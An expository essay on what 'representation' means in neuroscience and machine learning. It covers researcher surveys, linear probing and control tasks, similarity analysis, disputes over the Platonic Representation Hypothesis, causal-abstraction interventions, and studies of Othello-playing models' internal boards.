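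Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, find causal and teleological approaches inadequate and propose that mental representations are "falsifiable memory patterns". If a pattern is falsifiable only when the system can check it against later input, an image classifier that outputs a label and stops has no representations. Yet many researchers would regard the activations in its middle layers as standard examples of representations.

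These failures support the fourth premise but don't prove it. People used the word "temperature" long before they knew precisely what they were measuring. In the podcast discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Cao suggests temperature as a concept that the scientists using it managed to reform. The philosopher Edouard Machery agrees, but adds that by one account the reform took hundreds of years.

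Poldrack also argues that the relationship he describes does explain something. He gives the example of a greyscale photograph of his cat. It has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible levels of grey, so the number of possible pictures of that size is

$$256^{1{,}542{,}984}.$$

No system could learn a separate response to each of them. He argues that a system needs internal states that reflect the structure of the world in order to behave intelligently, and he thinks both brains and artificial networks have them. This is a good reason to expect some such states in any capable system, but it doesn't show that every state with a systematic relationship to the world contributes to the system's success. For example, the unit for the right lamp corresponds perfectly to the lamp but contributes nothing.

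*In Defense of Representation* (Markman and Dietrich, 2000) analyses objections to representation from within cognitive science and concludes that they apply to specific properties theorists attribute to representations, not to the notion itself. Agre's complaints about writing fit this description, since a state that isn't static or portable could still represent. Shea goes further and argues that one scheme of explanation covers both states that are independent of immediate input and simpler cases, and that it also applies to deep neural networks. His scheme is probably the best candidate for a common core. In his theory, a state's content can come from either a correlation or a structural correspondence, so the cases are unified by how the relation explains success.

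Even if Shea is right, evidence may not carry over from one case to another. Sundials and pendulum clocks share the function of telling the time, but seeing a pendulum clock work in a dark room doesn't show whether a sundial would work there. Likewise, two states could both represent in Shea's sense, but a researcher who tests for correlation might learn little about a state whose content comes from structure.

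### Favela and Machery's survey

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, studied how researchers apply the word "representation". They described experiments and asked whether various descriptions fitted the results, rather than asking for definitions. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. In all, 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, including anyone who couldn't say what the survey was about, they analysed the answers of 520 people (177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers). Most were in the United States.

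Each scenario described how part of the brain responded to pictures, such as faces. Participants used a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They rated whether the activity represented the pictures, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them. There were four studies:

- The first described either a single neuron or a whole brain area. This made very little difference to the answers.
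- In the second, the area responded either to faces alone or to faces and houses. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded to faces alone. For neuroscientists the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.059$, where Favela and Machery had set a threshold of 0.005 in advance).
- The third either reported only that the area's activity correlated with faces or also showed that the area belonged to a larger network. There was no evidence that this affected people's willingness to say "represents".
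- In the fourth, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house. Philosophers were less unwilling.

A very large majority in all three disciplines agreed that cognition involves representations. But in the first three studies, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain activity represented the pictures. They were more willing to say that it responded to them, processed them or carried information about them. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept seems imprecise. They suggest that scientists may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, which can't misrepresent fire.

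These survey results look more like evidence that researchers share one vague concept of representation than that they hold several precise ones. If some participants had meant Level 1 and others Level 3, the answers should have formed separate clusters, and the Level 3 group should have cared whether the area belonged to a larger network. Instead, the answers gathered around the middle of the scale, and the disciplines differed little. Participants were also less ready to say "represents" than "carries information", so they did not all mean Level 1.

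A researcher who knew several senses of "represents" might also have chosen the middle of the scale because the question didn't specify one. Middlebrooks reports a related objection from Cao, that people can use the word confidently in various ways that the survey may not have captured. Either way, the survey supports the advice to say what one means by the word. It is weaker evidence that several phenomena exist, because researchers can be unsure about a word even when it applies to only one kind of thing.

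### What the concept does for neuroscience

Favela and Machery suggest that scientists should reform the concept of representation or eliminate it. Richmond (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, a commentary with the same title as their survey, replies that this follows only if the concept is meant to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Concepts can have other uses. For example, engineers can apply the mathematics of fluids to road traffic without believing that traffic is a fluid. A survey that asked them whether traffic is a fluid would not show how the concept is useful to them.

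In Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, the concept's job is to let scientists use the structure of an animal's surroundings as a model of its brain. Suppose a mouse runs 6 metres east, then 8 metres north, then straight home. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the first two parts of its journey, the way home is

$$-(d_1 + d_2) = (-6, -8),$$

a distance of 10 metres. A neuroscientist who thinks of the brain as representing distances and directions will look for activity that changes as this running total changes. The geometry of the field then serves as a model of a process in the brain.

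Richmond calls the approach "methodological nominalism". It studies what scientists can do with representational notions and sets aside whether all representations share a property. Similarly, an ecologist can correctly explain a change in fish populations by the loss of trees, although biologists doubt that any single property makes something a fish or a tree. On this view, misrepresentations are cases that depart from the model. A neuroscientist may set them aside, as a mineralogist sets aside imperfect crystals, or study them for what they reveal about the mechanism, as when people see faces in electrical outlets.

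Richmond's account undermines the third premise, because a concept can have a single role in science without picking out a single property. The model still has to be accurate, so the account doesn't excuse loose claims about what a state represents. If someone says that the two-unit layer represents the right lamp and therefore expects the network's output to depend on that lamp, their model is wrong. But the account is less helpful for deciding whether a network has made an error by its own standards, because what counts as an error depends partly on what the researcher is trying to explain, as it does with Egan's gloss.

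### From several criteria to several phenomena

The first premise relies mostly on artefacts, but differences between maps and musical scores don't show that a machine's internal states differ in the same ways. Sprevak and Fallon warn that carrying over assumptions from external, conventional representations causes trouble. One such assumption could be that there must be many kinds of representation. A trained image classifier's activations are all numbers shaped by the same training process, so if they represent anything, they might all do so in the same way.

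The second premise does concern internal states, but separate criteria don't have to mean separate phenomena. People can have a cough without flu and flu without a cough, but flu is still one disease. Someone could similarly say that representation is use, and that information in a convenient format is only a sign of it. In a related example, Davis and colleagues describe five roles that place different and sometimes conflicting demands on a representation, but a single representation plays all five.

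The comparison with flu is limited because doctors know which virus causes flu, while researchers have no comparable explanation of why information, a usable format and use go together when they do. If someone found one, the argument for several phenomena would fail at the fourth premise. For now, that part of the conclusion is plausible but unproven.

The advice about evidence is more secure because it needs only the second premise, and it would hold even if representation were a single phenomenon. But "doesn't carry over" is slightly too strong. Baker and colleagues note that many researchers reasonably assume that a system probably uses information that is present, relevant and easy to extract. A successful probe can therefore be evidence that the system uses the information. The strength of that evidence depends on the system, and only an investigation of use can confirm that the information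 is used.

### Keeping, restricting or dropping the word

Scientists often work well with terms that have no agreed definition. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, observes that research hasn't been hindered by the lack of an agreed definition of neural representation. In the discussion with Middlebrooks, Favela compares the term to "gene", whose looseness may help different kinds of biologists talk to one another. Cao doesn't object when neuroscientists call correlated activity a representation, but she objects to switching between that sense and the mental one, as if finding the activity explained how people think.

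An essay in The Transmitter describes how researchers find units in an artificial network that respond much as cells in a primate's brain do, and how some conclude that the two systems have similar representations. The responses show that both systems contain information relevant to the task, but not that the rest of each system uses it in the same way.

Allowing several senses also risks letting researchers defend almost any claim by choosing a sense afterwards. For example, a researcher might claim that a network represents the speaker's mood, find that changing some activations has no effect on the output, and then claim only that the activations correlate with mood. Researchers can prevent this by stating the sense before the test. A Level 2 claim fails if the specified probe can't extract the information, and a Level 3 claim fails if the relevant interventions make no difference. Level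 1 claims are so easy to satisfy that researchers usually learn little about how a network works by confirming one.

Favela would rather abandon the word "representation". The survey suggests this is feasible, because neuroscientists and psychologists were more comfortable with terms such as "responds to" and "carries information about". A sentence such as "these activations carry information about the speaker's mood, but the network doesn't use it" is longer than one with "represents", but harder to misunderstand. The main drawback is that these terms don't capture error. If activity that usually responds to faces also responds to a house, "responds to" doesn't imply a mistake, so researchers would need another way to say there was one. The neuroscientist John Krakauer, who took part in the same discussion, wants to reserve the word for human thought. He says neurological illness can selectively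 destroy people's capacity for mental representation, which he distinguishes from activity that correlates with a stimulus. He would accept separate terms for the two.

*Representation with a capital 'R'* proposes using two spellings to distinguish two meanings. Lower-case "representation" means that a system encodes something, while "Representation" means that the encoding has a functional use within the system. By this standard, the two-unit layer represents both lamps but Represents only the left one. The paper argues that representational similarity analysis and encoding models (which predict brain activity from features of what an animal sees or does) are limited in what they reveal about function. It recommends explicitly modelling how one part of a system reads information from another.

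Baker and colleagues describe neural stitching, a method with a similar aim. Researchers feed one network's activations into the later layers of another. If the second network still performs well, its later layers can use what the first network encoded. This tests compatibility more directly than comparing patterns of similarity, because the result depends on what the later layers do with the activations.

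The capital letter makes it harder to present evidence of encoding as evidence of use. But it groups Level 1 with Level 2, so a tangled signal and one that a linear probe could read would both be lower-case representations. It also leaves open what the system uses the state to represent. If a network uses the wolf unit to choose a label, the unit meets the functional-use requirement whether it represents wolves or only animals that look like them.

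## What decoding information from a network shows

Most claims about what a trained network represents start with decoding, which means recovering some property of the input from the network's activations, usually with a linear probe. A high score is evidence about the network only if the probe couldn't easily have achieved it some other way, so it matters how the probe was trained and scored.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

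Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the middle layer of the image classifier encodes which way a chair faces. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect 1,000 photographs of chairs and label each one "left" or "right".
2. Run the photographs through the trained network, without changing its weights, and save the middle layer's activations $h$ for each.
3. Set 200 photographs aside for testing.
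4. On the other 800, adjust the probe's weights $w$ and constant $c$ until the probability below is close to 1 for chairs that face left and close to 0 for the rest.
5. Count how often the probe is right about the 200 test photographs.

$$p(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

For example, if $w \cdot h + c$ is 2 for a photograph, the probe gives "left" a probability of about 0.88. The test photographs matter because a layer with 1,000 units gives the probe enough weights to fit almost any labels, even random ones, on 800 photographs.

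Researchers also need a baseline to compare the score with. If 140 of the 200 test chairs face left, a probe that always outputs "left" is right 70% of the time, so 75% would be unimpressive. Researchers can also fit the same kind of probe to the raw pixels, or to the activations of a network with random weights. If those probes do just as well, training hasn't made the pose any easier to extract.

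### Two lamps and their product

The small network with two lamps shows what the score measures. No linear probe on its units $a$ (left lamp) and $b$ (right lamp) can always tell whether exactly one lamp is on. If the four combinations are equally likely, the best possible score is 75%, which a probe can get by answering "yes" whenever $a + b - 0.5$ is positive. Now add a third unit whose activation is the product $ab$:

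| $a$ | $b$ | Exactly one on? | $a + b - 0.5$ | $ab$ | $a + b - 2ab - 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 1.5 (wrong) | 1 | −0.5 |

The score rises from 75% to 100% because the format of the information has changed. The layer contains no more information than before, since anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can work out $ab$.

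The researcher could get the same improvement by changing the probe instead of the layer. A probe with one hidden unit that calculates $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ computes the product itself and gets all four cases right. Decodability therefore measures how well the information's format suits a particular probe.

Baker and colleagues point out that a linear decoding study makes two assumptions, one about which information is relevant and one about which format is usable. Neuroscientists make both when they say that cells in the infero-temporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system, represent what kind of object the animal sees. A linear probe is a reasonable choice for an artificial network because the network's units also compute weighted sums. But those units then apply a nonlinear function, so a later layer can recover information that a linear probe misses.

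A network could depend on information in a format that no linear probe can read. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step turns one scrambled pattern into another, and the final pattern decrypts to the right answer. A linear probe would find nothing at any of these steps, although the computation depends on the encrypted information throughout. Such computations are too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that computational demands of this sort may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

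### Control tasks

A more powerful probe finds more, but it may be computing something that the network never did. In 2019 the computer scientists John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. Suppose a probe uses a language model's activations to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, so "table" might always get label 7. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised each word's label.

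Hewitt and Liang's measure, selectivity, is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In an invented example, a linear probe that scores 96% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels has a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a large hidden layer might score 97% and 93%, a selectivity of 4 points. Its slightly higher accuracy would be weaker evidence about the model, because the probe can learn arbitrary labels almost as well.

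The lamps show why this comparison is useful. Two lamps have four on/off combinations, so there are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to them. A linear probe on $a$ and $b$ can reproduce 14 of these, and adding the product unit lets it reproduce all 16. The perfect score for "exactly one lamp is on" therefore doesn't distinguish that property from the others, because the enlarged layer makes every property of the two lamps equally easy to extract.

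Control tasks help separate what the network encodes from what the probe learns. But no comparison of probes would reveal that the network in the lamp example ignores the right lamp. According to Lampinen and colleagues, many researchers now take the pragmatic view that a pattern of activity counts as a representation if people can reliably decode the expected information from it and if changing it alters the system's behaviour in the expected way. A probe can test only the first of these conditions.

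### Representational similarity analysis

Unlike a probe, representational similarity analysis doesn't require the researcher to choose a property to test for first. It compares two systems by measuring how differently each one responds to the two pictures in every pair. With 100 pictures, each system gets a table of 4,950 differences, and the researcher calculates how closely the two tables correlate. The tables are the same size however many units or cells each system has, so the method can compare a network with a brain.

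The lamp network shows two ways in which such a comparison can mislead. The layers $(a, b)$ and $(a, b, ab)$ contain exactly the same information, but if we measure differences by squared distance, their tables have a correlation of only about 0.69. Conversely, two networks that share the layer $(a, b)$ have identical tables, and so a correlation of 1, even if one outputs $a$, the state of the left lamp, and the other outputs $b$, the state of the right lamp.

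### Simple features that dominate a layer

Another problem is that the properties that stand out most in a layer of a real network may not be the ones that matter most to the computation. Lampinen and colleagues discuss experiments that three of them published in 2024. The three trained small networks to report two properties of a string of binary inputs. One was easy, because a weighted sum of the inputs gives the answer, and the other was hard and highly nonlinear. The networks learned to report both without error on new inputs.

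The researchers then examined the last layer before the output. The easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer's activations and the hard one for only about 5%, even though the output stage performs the same simple linear classification for both. Most units responded to the easy property, and even units that carried information about the hard one usually responded more to the easy one.

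To see how this affects a similarity analysis, suppose a layer has two units. One is 3 or −3 depending on the easy property, and the other is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The output stage can read both properties perfectly by giving the second unit a larger weight. But the squared distance between two inputs is 36 if they differ only in the easy property, 4 if they differ only in the hard one, and 40 if they differ in both. If all four combinations are equally common, this layer's table of squared distances has a correlation of 0.99 with the table for a layer containing only the first unit, and −0.41 with the table for a layer containing only the second.

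Lampinen and colleagues report the same kind of result for trained networks. A network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task didn't look particularly similar to one another. When each network learned several properties, networks trained on hard properties resembled networks trained on easy ones more than they resembled each other.

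The researchers found two main causes. Networks tend to learn simple properties first, and properties learned early end up more prominent. When the researchers trained a network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed. Networks can also compute a complicated property in several ways, so two networks may solve the same problem with patterns that don't match. Lampinen and colleagues say similar biases appear in other kinds of network, including transformers, the kind behind most language models.

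These analyses are arguably accurate, since the easy property does take up more of the layer. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this point, and they stress that the easy property does affect the output. The mistake is to treat a property's share of the variance as a measure of its importance. Ignoring variance altogether wouldn't help, since many of the smaller variations in a layer are only noise.

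### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) draws the best-known conclusion from comparisons like these. It proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things.

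Their main measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item $i$, find the $k$ other items whose activations are most similar to it in model A, a set written $N_A(i)$, and do the same for model B. The score is the average share of neighbours the models have in common:

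$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

In an earlier comparison of 78 vision models, Huh and colleagues found that models that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with vision models. But the highest score between language and vision was only about 0.16 out of 1, which means that with $k = 10$ the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is about 16 times what chance would produce, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether it indicates strong or poor agreement.

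The step from these scores to reality rests on a mathematical argument about an idealised world. It concerns networks that learn to distinguish things that occur together from things paired at random. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to two things approaches, apart from a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

This quantity is high when two things occur together more often than chance would predict. If boats and buoys each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% of scenes by chance. If they appear together in 4%, the value is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If every event also had exactly one picture and exactly one description, two pictures would occur together as often as their matching descriptions, and a vision model and a language model would arrive at the same similarities.

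Huh and colleagues acknowledge that pictures and descriptions don't correspond one to one. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words may not convey what it is like to watch an eclipse. They suggest that two models can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. Their finding that agreement increased when they used more detailed captions gives this some support.

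Lampinen and colleagues mention a less ambitious explanation, that different systems mainly share the easiest features, which dominate all their activations. They also allow that the similarity might reflect real constraints on how any learning system can solve its problems. The similarity scores don't show which explanation is right.

### Disputes about the measurements in 2026

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) re-examined the measurements and showed that some similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when their activations are unrelated. One reason is that layers with more units tend to be more similar by chance. Depth also matters, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers that could match well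 by chance, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that scores rarely exceed by chance. They then rescaled each real score:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

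For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between the language model's capability and centered kernel alignment, which compares the models' whole tables of similarities, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on an overall arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

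*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the neighbour results. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be almost any other vehicle, so two models can agree because the set contains nothing closer. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle for the vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

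The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection. Models of the same kind, such as two vision models, also continued to agree in the larger collection, so having more items to choose from doesn't fully explain the fall. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange items differently within them, and that more detailed captions don't remove the difference. They also report that the trend towards more agreement levels off in recent language models.

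*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement than either of these studies. The researchers linked all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that connects every item. More capable models shared more of these links, even after correction for chance. The trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. The researchers took this as evidence that models agree on overall structure as well as on neighbours, but much less on exact distances.

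Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies seem to conflict mostly because they test for different kinds of agreement. Every spanning tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the models shared, so the tree measure largely repeats the neighbour measure. Shi and colleagues also attribute the loss of overall agreement in Gröger and colleagues' results to how the correction handles the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, a trend in the original direction remained. They therefore consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

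The finding that has held up best is that vision and language models group things in broadly similar ways, far more than chance would produce. This is much less than a shared representation of reality. It is compatible with Huh and colleagues' suggestion that captions leave out much of what pictures contain, but if that is right, training larger models on the same captions wouldn't supply the missing information.

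### From agreement between models to content

*The Concept of Representation in ML*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that similarity scores can't solve the disjunction problem. In the wolf example, two classifiers that respond to huskies as they do to wolves may have perfectly matching activations, but the match doesn't show whether both represent wolves and mistake huskies for them, or both represent wolf-like animals and are making no mistake. The paper recommends studying what later parts of each model do with the activations, because that use helps determine what the activations represent.

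The paper also takes Gröger and colleagues' results as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, but these are two different problems. Shuffling captions measures how much similarity arises by chance, and a better correction could remove that part completely. The question about wolves and huskies would remain, because the similarity between the two classifiers isn't due to chance.

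Another ICML paper, *Reality and Practice*, accepts that models are becoming more alike but denies that the mathematics supports the reference to Plato. The argument about boats and buoys shows that models converge on how often things occur together in the data. People wrote the captions and chose what to photograph, so the shared pattern may partly reflect human practices, which change over time. Huh and colleagues can answer that by "reality" they mean the probabilities of events that generate the data. That use is defensible, but it makes their claim more modest than its name suggests. Two models that learned a common misconception from people would agree with each other while being wrong about the world.

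### Correlation and mechanism

Neuroscience has a similar gap between finding a pattern and explaining a system. In *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, Guest and Martin criticise inferring how the brain works from correlations in brain recordings. Their title comes from Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake can't include a cake, even a small one, as an ingredient. Their main example is the cognitive map, which researchers infer from cells that fire at particular places. Like the picture in the head, the map needs a reader, and an account that leaves the reading unexplained assumes part of what it is meant to explain.

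Guest and Martin argue that the firing of these cells itself needs explaining, and that one thing that needs explaining can't explain another. The second claim is too strong, because the moon's orbit explains the tides even though the orbit needs an explanation too. Their better point is that calling the cells a map leaves out the process that connects positions on the map to the surroundings and the process that plans a route. Defenders of the cognitive map need evidence about those processes as well as about the cells.

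The same applies to the direction in the image classifier that tracks the chair's pose. The researcher chose the property, labelled the photographs and trained the probe that decodes the pose. The result is a reliable pattern in the activations that still needs an explanation. That explanation would have to identify which later units respond to this direction and what they compute from it.

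## What changing a network's internal states shows

A researcher can test whether later parts of a network respond to a state by changing the state and checking whether the output changes. A simpler version of the two-lamp network, with only one lamp as input, shows what this adds to probing. Its middle layer has two units, $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The output is $y = a$, so no later unit uses $b$.

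A probe on either unit is always right. But when the lamp is on, setting $b$ to 0 leaves the output at 1, while setting $a$ to 0 changes the output to 0. The network therefore uses $a$ and not $b$, although the two are equally easy to decode.

It also matters how the researcher chooses the change. A probe fitted to both units may divide its weight between them, because $0.5a + 0.5b$ tracks the lamp as well as $a$ does. Subtracting 1 from both units moves the layer along the probe's direction and turns the output off, but only because of the change to $a$. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses the probe's direction. A successful edit is evidence that at least part of the change matters, but it doesn't show that every part does.

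### Ablation, patching and interchange interventions

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which a researcher replaces a state's activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. If the network then gets worse at one task but not at others, the state probably contributes to that task. It is harder to tell what the state contributes, because many kinds of damage could make a network worse. Zero also isn't always a neutral value. In the lamp network, setting $a$ to 0 gives the unit the value it has when the lamp is off, rather than removing information about the lamp.

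In activation patching, a researcher saves some of a network's activations on one input, then runs the network on another input with the saved activations in place of the new ones. For example, the researcher could give the image classifier a photograph of a husky but set its wolf unit to the value it had for a photograph of a wolf. If the score for "wolf" rises, the classifier uses the unit. This doesn't settle whether the unit represents wolves or wolf-like animals.

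*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* calls such swaps interchange interventions, though some researchers call them activation patching or resampling ablation. Their advantage is that the network itself produces each inserted value for some input. They are also precise enough to test a hypothesis about the algorithm a network runs.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

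Suppose a network receives four numbers, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "yes" only when the number of 1s is even. One algorithm checks whether the first number equals the second and whether the third equals the fourth, then answers "yes" if the two checks give the same result. Another algorithm does the same but pairs the first number with the third and the second with the fourth. Both algorithms give the same, correct answers for all 16 possible inputs.

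A simplified version of a network in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* has four middle units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1),$$
$$h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3).$$

Its output is $|h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4|$, where 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no". The hypothesis is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together hold the result of the first algorithm's first check.

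We can test this by running the network on 1, 1, 1, 0, which sets the middle units to 0, 0, 1, 0 and gives the answer "no". On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first two units are 1 and 0. If we copy these two values into the first run, the units become 1, 0, 1, 0 and the answer changes to "yes". The first algorithm predicts this change because both of its checks now indicate a mismatch. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead held the second algorithm's check on the first and third numbers, the swap would have changed nothing, since those numbers are both 1 in both inputs.

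An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that interventions have matching effects. In symbols,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. "Run" gives the resulting values, $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates the intervention into one on the algorithm. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

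Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}.$$

Over all possible pairs of inputs, the first algorithm scores 100% in this example. The second scores 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

### Editing the board in an Othello network

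The best-known use of interventions to test for an internal model of the world involves the board game Othello. On each turn, a player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a line between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave the model each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board.

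After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games. When they tested this copy on games with all the openings, its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer, compared with 25% or more on an untrained network.

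To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square, then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the original information. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

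In 1,000 positions from legal games, the edited model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the edited boards. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These results are much stronger evidence than a drop in performance after ablation, because the predictions changed to the moves that the edited board allowed. The results on impossible positions also make it unlikely that the model was recalling whole boards from training.

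### Squares that are "mine" or "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same trained model and found a simpler, linear description. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only 75% accuracy, but those for "mine" (a disc belonging to the player about to move), "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%.

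The difference resembles the problem of the two lamps and their product. Let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let $m$ be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". If $c$ is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

$$c = tm.$$

Unlike a linear probe, a probe with a hidden layer can compute this product from $t$ and $m$, which would explain why the 2022 probes recovered the colours.

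With the new categories, Nanda and colleagues could edit a square by adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer. When they changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they emptied an occupied square, the average was 0.02, compared with 2.73.

The earlier edits also worked, although they treated discs as black or white rather than "mine" or "yours". On any single turn, all the black discs are "mine" or all of them are "yours", so an edit on that turn fits either description. The two descriptions differ only over several turns, because the direction for "mine" picks out black discs on black's turns and white discs on white's. This makes the state deictic, like Pengi's state for the bee that is chasing it. Interventions can therefore show that a model uses a state before anyone has found the best description of what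 the state represents.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. If the network uses it to calculate gravity, the second description seems more natural, because Newton's law contains the squared distance. Similarly, the legal moves in Othello depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, and it makes no difference whether those discs are black or white.

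### A coherent board or a collection of local rules

The edits show that information about individual squares affects the model's predictions, but not that the network represents the board as a single, coherent whole. Suppose one part of the network applies the rule "E4 is legal if it is empty, D4 is yours and C4 is mine", and other parts apply similar rules for other squares. If these parts read the edited states, the edits would work even if nothing else combined the squares into a board.

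Nanda and colleagues found early signs that the model's internal board doesn't fully explain its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where the probes got every square right. A simpler method could work late in a game, when most empty squares may be legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions correctly in the second half of games, with an average of 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. They suggest the model may use several methods together.

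In 2024 a group led by a researcher who publishes as jylin04 went further and described the Othello model's computations as "bags of heuristics". Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, see this as support for their own results, which come from a different kind of test. They ask what a model falls back on when it has to learn something new from a few examples:

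1. Give every possible Othello board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train an Othello model a little further on a small set of games with these labels.
3. See which labels it predicts for other games.
4. Repeat with many different random labellings.

If a model relies on the board, it should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board and be able to give different labels to games that lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues score each of these from 0 to 1. A transformer first trained on Othello games scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second, while one without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Earlier training on Othello made all five kinds of network they tested worse at distinguishing boards.

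The models tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some squares wrong but exactly the right legal moves. This makes sense because the original training never rewarded the model for distinguishing boards that allow the same moves.

They found a more striking failure in a transformer that predicted planets' orbits very accurately. When they trained it further to predict gravitational force, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law. They fitted equations to these predictions and found a different law for each sample of solar systems. One law made the force depend on $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the masses.

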